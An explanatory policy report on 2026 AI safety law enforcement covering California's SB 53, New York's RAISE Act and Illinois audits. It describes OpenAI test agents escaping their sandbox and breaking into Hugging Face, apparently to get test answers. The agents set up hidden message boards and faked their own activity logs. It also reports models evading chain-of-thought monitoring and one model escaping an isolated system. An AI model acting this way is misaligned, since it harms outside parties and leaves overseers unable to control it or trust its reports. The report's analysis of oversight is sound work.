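The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI twice in 2026 of breaking SB 53. The February complaint concerned the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and the September complaint concerned three more releases, the latest of which was GPT-6 Astra. Both were public allegations rather than lawsuits, because only the Attorney General can sue for the act's penalties. Enforcing a company's safety framework requires a specific promise in the framework, public evidence that the company broke it, an official willing to sue, and a penalty large enough to matter.

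OpenAI had already released all of these models when the Midas Project complained, so even a quick, successful lawsuit would have penalized the company for a launch without preventing it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. Paying ChatGPT users could use it immediately, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI held back full API access and reserved riskier security work for vetted professionals.

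OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" capability in cybersecurity, a first for any of its launches, according to the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A High model can, for example, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. It therefore chose the more cautious rating.

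The rating comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety policy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the launch.

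OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had explained its reading in the system card. It had concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. He thought OpenAI did not want to admit that it had not followed its plan or updated it before the release.

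The Attorney General could have won this case by persuading a court that a High cyber rating alone triggered the safeguards, as the Midas Project believed, or by accepting OpenAI's reading and proving that the model had long-range autonomy. The second approach would have been difficult because OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy, and outsiders were unlikely to have a better one. The Midas Project did have some evidence, since an older and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's system card also described GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks".

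OpenAI was cautious when it was uncertain about the model's hacking ability, but much less so when it was uncertain about the model's autonomy. These positions may be consistent, since OpenAI reported that the model passed the hacking thresholds but did not show long-range autonomy in the indirect tests. Still, OpenAI interpreted its own rule and judged its own model, and both decisions allowed it to launch without the extra safeguards.

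### GPT-5.6 and Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company names as its official framework under SB 53. The document covers cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each area except manipulation, it describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability.

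On 14 September the Midas Project published an analysis alleging at least three violations. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not published a risk tier in any area for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or Astra in September. The Midas Project also found no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which does not include that category.

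OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular laws. It did not explain why the tiers were missing.

The complaint about tiers is weaker than it first appears, because OpenAI never explicitly promised to publish a model's tier. It wrote, "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers", and promised to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches. OpenAI could argue that it had assigned tiers privately, or that doing so was not practicable. In cybersecurity, leaving out the tier makes little difference, because the description of tier 2 repeats much of the older definition of High. OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical", the level above High, so a reader could guess that it belonged in tier 3.

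The complaint about loss of control is stronger. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and it did not add "where practicable". SB 53 separately requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which includes the risk of a model evading its developer's control.

In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported that such models could evade its monitoring of their written reasoning when testers told them to. OpenAI could cite this as a relevant disclosure, since the description of tier 2 for loss of control includes reliably evading this kind of monitoring. But OpenAI did not connect the finding to the tier 2 description, and a reader cannot tell which tier the company thought Astra had reached.

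### What outsiders can see

The Midas Project based both complaints on documents that OpenAI had chosen to publish. Outsiders can find omissions this way, since anyone can search a system card for a missing section, but they can't easily tell whether the company ran a test carelessly or switched off a safeguard after describing it accurately.

The state's investigation of OpenAI shows how much a company can leave out of its public disclosures. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Even the California Attorney General had trouble getting details. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with some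 public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

Before SB 53 took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state might enforce the act only in fairly egregious cases.

### The Attorney General's response

In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The office may have examined the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint and found no violation, or it may never have opened a case.

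The California Attorney General's Office became much more active after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. In September it opened a formal investigation, and at the end of the month it subpoenaed OpenAI. The office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the Attorney General as saying that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

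On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, but the claims named at the head of the complaint are unfair competition and public nuisance, not violations of SB 53. The complaint does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to a ground in SB 53. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

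One good reason to prefer the older laws is that they offer more remedies than SB 53, which provides only for a penalty. Under the older laws, the state can ask a court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, return money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations. SB 53 also fits the break-in poorly. Pho reported that state officials had already decided the incident did not meet the act's reporting threshold. The framework's limited scope would have weakened a claim that OpenAI broke it, since OpenAI applies its risk assessments to models it has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

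By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Attorney General had sought a penalty from any company under SB 53. The act had been in force for only eleven months, and state investigations often take longer. Companies may also have corrected problems after private warnings. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

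### A fine of $1 million

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million. A company at the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 17.5 hours, and a company with $20 billion in annual revenue does so in about 26 minutes. If a court agreed with the Midas Project about all three releases and imposed the maximum for each, the penalties would total $3 million. That is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smaller company and 0.015% for the larger one.

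It is more important to compare the fine with the cost of keeping a promise. Suppose a promised safety test would delay a launch by one week, and the company expects the model to earn $1 billion a year. The delay would cost about $19 million in revenue. The fine for skipping the test would be at most $1 million if it counted as one violation. If the company thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught and fined, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000.

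Companies have other reasons to keep their promises. They don't want to harm people or lose customers, and their safety staff may object if they break them. But these pressures existed before SB 53, when the same policies were voluntary. The act adds to them mainly by making a broken promise illegal, which lets journalists and watchdogs accuse a company of breaking the law.

The penalty in the November suit is smaller per violation, at $2,500 for each defendant. The state has sued two OpenAI entities, so it would have to prove 200 violations by each to reach $1 million. The total could be much higher if a court counted every misled customer separately. A court order to change how it tests models would probably matter more to OpenAI than either sum.

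### Whether promises became vaguer

The February dispute should have reminded every developer's lawyers that SB 53 makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. OpenAI published its new framework about three months later.

Its main commitments differ greatly in how easily the state could prove a breach.

| What OpenAI wrote in the Frontier Governance Framework | What the state would have to prove |
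|---|---|
| It uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | That a tier was both appropriate and practicable |
| It adapts safeguards to the model "as appropriate" | That the safeguards it chose were inappropriate |
| It "may" seek advice from outside experts | Nothing it could prove, since OpenAI is free not to |
| It does not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | That the risk was unacceptable by OpenAI's own standard |
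| It publishes details of its risk assessments at launch | That the details were missing |
| It publishes material changes to the framework within 30 days | That it missed the deadline |

The new framework's firmest promises concern paperwork, while its promises about safety mostly depend on OpenAI's judgement. Under the earlier Preparedness Framework, a High rating triggered specific safeguards, so the Midas Project could argue in February that some were missing. Forlini reports that each tier in the new framework also has its own mitigations, but the document does not list any by tier. A similar complaint would therefore be harder to make today.

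OpenAI kept the older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and wrote that the two documents together describe its practices. It also wrote that the Preparedness Framework includes some practices that go beyond current legal requirements. But because OpenAI named only the newer document as its framework under SB 53, the Attorney General may be unable to enforce the more specific commitments in the older one. A court might disagree, particularly because the newer document refers readers to the older one for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. If OpenAI lied about following the older policy, the act's ban on false statements might still apply.

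The new framework is broader in some ways. It added loss of control as a category, which the Midas Project needed to make its best argument in September. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", which is a fair description of a young science and also a useful legal hedge. The company also had to write one document for both California and the EU, which may explain some of the general language. The changes are what one would expect if SB 53 encouraged vagueness, but they do not prove that it did.

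Frameworks were also vague before the act took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, and many elements were missing or under-specified. SB 53 may therefore have preserved an existing weakness more than it created a new one. Repeating the study on the 2026 versions would help settle this.

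### Outside verification

Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, is the most detailed study of SB 53 so far. It notes that within a year of the law's passage, models had exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, risks that were hypothetical when the law passed. It expects such incidents to become more frequent and serious. It also describes several basic questions as undecided, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. California's early decisions on these questions could shape its approach for years.

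The level of detail required in frameworks matters most for the Midas Project's complaints. If California had expected every framework to name the tests a company would run and the results that would trigger each safeguard, OpenAI would have had less room to call its February wording ambiguous. The state would only have to insist that each company state its own safety standard clearly enough for someone else to check, without setting the standard itself.

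The complaints also support Ziosi's recommendation of stronger outside evaluation. Government bodies are supposed to be able to check companies' claims, but in both cases a small nonprofit with access only to public documents did the checking. An independent evaluator with access to GPT-5.3-Codex could have tested its autonomy before launch and interpreted the safeguards clause without a stake in the outcome. The evaluator might still have been unsure about autonomy, given the limits of current tests, and would need protection from pressure if OpenAI were paying for the evaluation. One member of the study's advisory group has since joined OpenAI, though the recommendation would subject the company to more scrutiny.

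## The OpenAI test models that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible, while agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. A requirement to obtain a licence before launch would not have applied to the research model.

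The break-in began around 10 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI discovered its link to the break-in on 20 July, notified Hugging Face and disclosed the link publicly on 21 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI also contacted law enforcement and other, unnamed government authorities.

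In late May, an OpenAI team had already noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which the act limits to four types. The definition applies whether or not the developer has launched the model. It could therefore cover OpenAI's research model if training took more than 10^26 operations. This is likely because OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

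| Kind of incident | Did the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, resulting in death or bodily injury | No. There were no known injuries, and OpenAI reported no theft of weights. |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No. The harm was far below the level that the act treats as catastrophic. |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but there were no known injuries. |
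| A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour | Arguable |

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office said SB 53 is not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The office was clearly right about the first three kinds of incident. The fourth is harder to judge, and in his reported remarks Snow did not explain why the office ruled it out.

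KQED attributes the result partly to an exception for safety evaluations. But that exception applies only to the fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer, and only to evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking inside a closed environment. The agents went further by setting up hidden message boards, and METR found that they had faked parts of their own activity logs. This looks much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

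OpenAI could reply that the agents mostly exploited software flaws, which is not deception, and that the act does not explain when an increase in catastrophic risk is "material". The legislative findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) favour a broader reading, because they describe incident reporting as a way for the government to respond when models develop advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" about loss of control.

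If the fourth kind did apply, the reporting deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered the incident. If the 15 days ran from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. If they ran from the end of May, it would have had to report by mid-June, more than three weeks before the break-in. A court might not accept that the company had discovered an incident when one team saw something odd. Even if OpenAI had reported early, the state could not have halted the tests.

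The act's quarterly summaries might not have helped either. They cover risks from internal use, and a company could argue that a model still being tested is not yet in use.

### The same incident under other laws

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would probably have covered the break-in. It defined a safety incident to include a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. Later amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53, including its definition of an incident. Under the final version, as under SB 53, whether OpenAI had to report the break-in would depend on whether the agents' conduct counted as deception. If it did, OpenAI would have had only 72 hours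 to report.

In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office since August 2025. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, gives a developer five days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI has signed the code, so its deadline would have been 25 July.

That duty probably didn't cover OpenAI's research model, because the AI Act excludes research and testing on a model before it enters the market. But OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents running on it copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. There was a good case for reporting at least that part. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have said publicly whether OpenAI reported it.

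The Commission could not yet have enforced the duty, because its powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines began on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. In the days before, an official spoke of keeping up a "constructive dialogue" with developers, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called Europe's response to the break-in "silence". The Commission may have been in touch with OpenAI privately.

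China's filing rules would not have applied to the test models, because they cover only services offered to the public. Chinese criminal and cybersecurity law might still have applied to the break-in.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

In July, Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was a strong law, though he did not consider the work finished. By September he regarded the veto of SB 1047 as a mistake and told Mission Local, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047".

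He is probably right about reporting. SB 1047 defined a safety incident in nearly the same way as New York's original bill, without requiring death or injury, and gave developers 72 hours to tell the Attorney General. The state would still have had to accept that the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Hundreds of agents working together to break into another company seems like reasonable evidence of that.

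It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. Its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not cover training or reasonable evaluation, and the break-in happened during an evaluation. Its shutdown requirement would have added little, because OpenAI could already stop its tests. OpenAI was slow to do so because it had not noticed the problem, and it began stopping them once it understood the alarm.

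Annual audits might have helped if an auditor had found that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover these tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that mandatory audits and a duty to take further precautions could have helped prevent such incidents. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had urged Newsom to reject the bill, told Mission Local they had no regrets. Khanna would prefer a federal institute that regulates reinforcement learning, the type of training he blames for the incident.

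### Proposals to extend SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and guard against them bypassing internal security controls.

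OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would plainly cover the Hugging Face break-in. It might not cover what the agents did inside OpenAI in May and June, when an early report would have been most useful. The word "could" might bring in some near misses, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that no third party was yet at risk. A better definition would also include cases where agents defeat the developer's own containment without being asked to, even if they harm nobody outside the company.

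Governor Newsom responded on 10 August by announcing a state programme to use AI to find security flaws and defend critical infrastructure (Governor of California, 2026). The programme may help future victims, but it puts no duty on the developers. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that on 18 September he ordered state agencies to draft new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. At an October hearing with AI executives, lawmakers called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

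The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of incident and have verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models.
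- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit the development and use of AI that designs its own successors.

These proposals go well beyond OpenAI's request and would give California power over a model during training. The shutdown power has attracted the most attention, but it would probably not have changed the outcome in July. According to Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, it is meant for companies that refuse to contain a dangerous system. OpenAI did not refuse. Wider reporting and independent testing would have had a better chance of exposing the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face.

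So far, California has passed only the two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, and neither requires audits yet. They made California the third state with such a system, after Connecticut and Virginia, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

The legislature does not appear to have changed SB 53's definition of an incident by early December. Its session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's request, and the November recommendations are a blueprint for new bills. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

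### The case against regulating internal tests

A regulator would struggle to inspect tests that the developer itself does not fully understand. OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages in mid-May, and the company did not grasp the full problem until July. OpenAI confined the work of outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research to an 18-day period and got them to agree not to examine how well it had responded. A state inspector could demand more access, but would need skilled staff, who are hard to find. In July, the EU's AI Office had 38 people on its safety team to cover every major developer.

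Strict rules could also make safety tests less informative. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. If the law had required that setup for every test, the break-in might not have happened, but the company would have learned less about what its models could do.

A broad reporting duty would also cover escapes that testers asked for. A researcher once challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system, and it succeeded. If companies had to report every such escape, officials would receive many reports of tests that had worked as intended. Worse, a company could avoid reporting by running fewer difficult tests. Exempting requested escapes would solve much of this, as long as the exemption didn't cover anything the model did beyond its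 instructions.

OpenAI's response gives some idea of how much development slows under stronger precautions. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first announcement that new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". It later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. These were emergency measures after a serious accident, so precautions taken from the start would probably slow development less.

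A monitoring requirement is more promising because it need not restrict what the model can try. OpenAI already had software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not use it in these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or testing.

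California could legally require every large developer to do this. Monitoring would not catch everything, as OpenAI's tests of Astra showed. But an inspector could far more easily check whether a company had switched on its monitoring than whether its test environment contained an undiscovered flaw.

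## New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter frontier AI law than California's SB 53 in June 2025, but the state later replaced it. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, drops that ban and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, imposes higher fines for repeat violations and creates a specialised state office.

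### The ban in the June 2025 text

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contains a one-sentence ban. A large developer "shall not deploy" a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The scope of the ban depends on the bill's definitions.

Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. Harm from a person's misuse of the model counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented it.

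Deploying a model included using it inside the company as well as making it available to others. Training, development and evaluation were exempt.

The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also applied to a smaller model trained on a frontier model's outputs, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, running Heron's 50,000 chips for 50 hours would cost $5 million and perform about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The ban could therefore apply to a distilled model trained with less than 4% of the 10^26-operation threshold.

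Heron would have been covered, since its training cost about $216 million at that price. Suppose tests before day 100 showed that Heron could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards failed one time in five. The developer could have kept training and testing it. From day 101, the ban would have applied to staff use, but the developer might have concluded that a few hundred vetted engineers could use Heron safely. The public launch on day 221 would have given far more people, some of them malicious, access to a model with the same weak safeguards, so launching without better filters would probably have been illegal. Releasing the weights on day 300 would have been the hardest step to defend.

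The developer would have made each of these decisions without asking for approval. If the attorney general disagreed, the state could have sued for up to $10 million, or $30 million for a later violation, and asked for an injunction. A judge would then have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. The bill set no numerical threshold, so the two sides might have argued over whether a one in 10,000 chance of a mass-casualty attack was too high.

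The state would first have had to learn of the danger. The bill required the company to keep detailed test records but not to submit them to the state. It let the attorney general see the safety protocol with almost no redactions, and it required the company to report safety incidents within 72 hours. If the break-in on day 150 qualified as a safety incident and the company learned of it at once, the state would have known by day 153, which was 68 days before launch. That might have been enough time to get a court order keeping Heron offline, a remedy SB 53 does not provide.

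### How the ban disappeared

Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". Lawmakers introduced the amendment in January and finished passing it on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Wiley.

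The amendment repealed and replaced the whole article. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, or around 19 March, so the ban may technically have been in force for about a week, though there is no sign that anyone used it.

Hochul's objection had merit, because "unreasonable" is a vague standard for a company deciding whether to launch. But the legislature could have fixed this by specifying the tests or a risk threshold. The final act lets each company choose its own thresholds, which is barely more specific.

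Senate bill 6953-B, which the amendment identifies as the text it replaced, contains no outside audit requirement and no whistleblower protections. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, by the law firm Cooley, nonetheless lists both among the things New York gave up, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) also reports the loss of an audit requirement. These accounts may be describing an earlier draft, since the New York State Senate's first draft did have a section on employees' rights.

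After the Senate passed the bill, its sponsor, Gounardes (2025), compared it to requiring seat belts and airbags in cars. The comparison fits the June text better than the final act, because a carmaker can't sell a car without seat belts, while the final act lets a developer decide which safeguards its model needs.

### The law from January 2027

The replacement text, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, differs from the June version in almost every important way.

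| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed on 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing; some distilled models | Over 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| Harm addressed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
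| Deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Incidents to report | Actual harm, and failures that showed an increased risk of it | The same four kinds as in California |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunction under the act | Yes | No |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

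The change from spending to revenue reduces the obligations of a company with a powerful model and few customers. A start-up that spent $150 million training one model and earned $50 million would have come under the ban in the June version. Under the final act, it would have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework.

Most of a large developer's duties are the same as under SB 53, including regular summaries of the risks of internal use. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the framework and transparency report requirements as identical in the two states.

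New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't extend the deadline by delaying its own decision about whether one did.

New York's fines are also higher for repeat violations. Three violations could cost a large developer $7 million, compared with $3 million in California and $70 million under the RAISE Act's June text.

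The final RAISE Act is weaker than California's law in one respect, because it has no whistleblower section, while California protects safety staff who report dangers from frontier models. However, in September the New York attorney general's office publicised a portal for tech workers with information about dangerous or illegal AI development (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

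### Whether the new office could delay a launch

The office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. In September, Hochul appointed its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November and that large developers must register by 1 January. The attorney general, Letitia James, has set up a separate unit to bring cases under the act.

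The registration rule is the closest New York comes to a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. Heron's developer would have to file before day 1 if it trained the model in New York, or by day 101 if it trained the model in Texas and its New York staff began using it that day.

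But the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. DIGIT learns nothing from it about Heron's abilities, and the act does not let the office reject a company because its model is dangerous. A company that operates without filing faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. If Heron's developer had still not filed 100 days after launch, the penalty would come to $100,000, which is trivial for a company of its size. The attorney general could seek a larger fine for the missing document, but the act does not provide for an order to take Heron offline.

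DIGIT can write rules to implement the act and can consider additional reporting requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks or more information after an incident. Cooley notes that California's agency has no similar power. DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules by early December.

If DIGIT required every transparency report 30 days before launch, Heron's developer would have to finish its report by day 191 and wait, and the office could use the month to ask questions. The developer would have a strong argument against the rule, because the act lets it publish the report when it deploys the model. The office would have an even weaker legal case for refusing a disclosure statement until it was satisfied with the model's test results. China's CAC turned filing into de facto licensing without amending the law, but if DIGIT tried to do the same, an American company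 could challenge it in court.

DIGIT can therefore probably delay a launch only when a company has not registered or paid, and even then the penalty is a fine. Hochul said in September that the state could look into requiring an AI "kill switch". Forcing a company to use one would almost certainly need new legislation.

DIGIT may have more influence through the information it collects. Its parent department already handles reports of cyber incidents at financial companies, and the act lets DIGIT pass safety reports to other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing these reports securely with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. An agency in another state might then be able to act on a report when DIGIT lacks the power to do so.

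### Illinois's outside audits

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the act goes further than California's and New York's laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

The audits begin on 1 January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the law on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). Auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of it, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency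 and attorney general (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

An auditor with access to internal records could have checked one of the Midas Project's complaints, that OpenAI had not put its promised safeguards in place. But a yearly audit may come months after a launch, and the auditor can't require a company to withdraw a model. The auditor also has little to check if the company's framework is vague.

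OpenAI has endorsed the similar state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, which is called preemption. The Trump administration has been trying to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge such laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

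In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law can already override a state law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. By late November the statement was still a proposal, and neither it nor the task force had led to a court ruling on preemption.

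Legal pressure may still have had an effect in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and the legislature rewrote it before any court ruled. In May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices. EPIC complained that it removed important safety and testing requirements. But Colorado had amended the act before, so the lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the rewrite.

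In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft in June that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan as a cosponsor, is more limited. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

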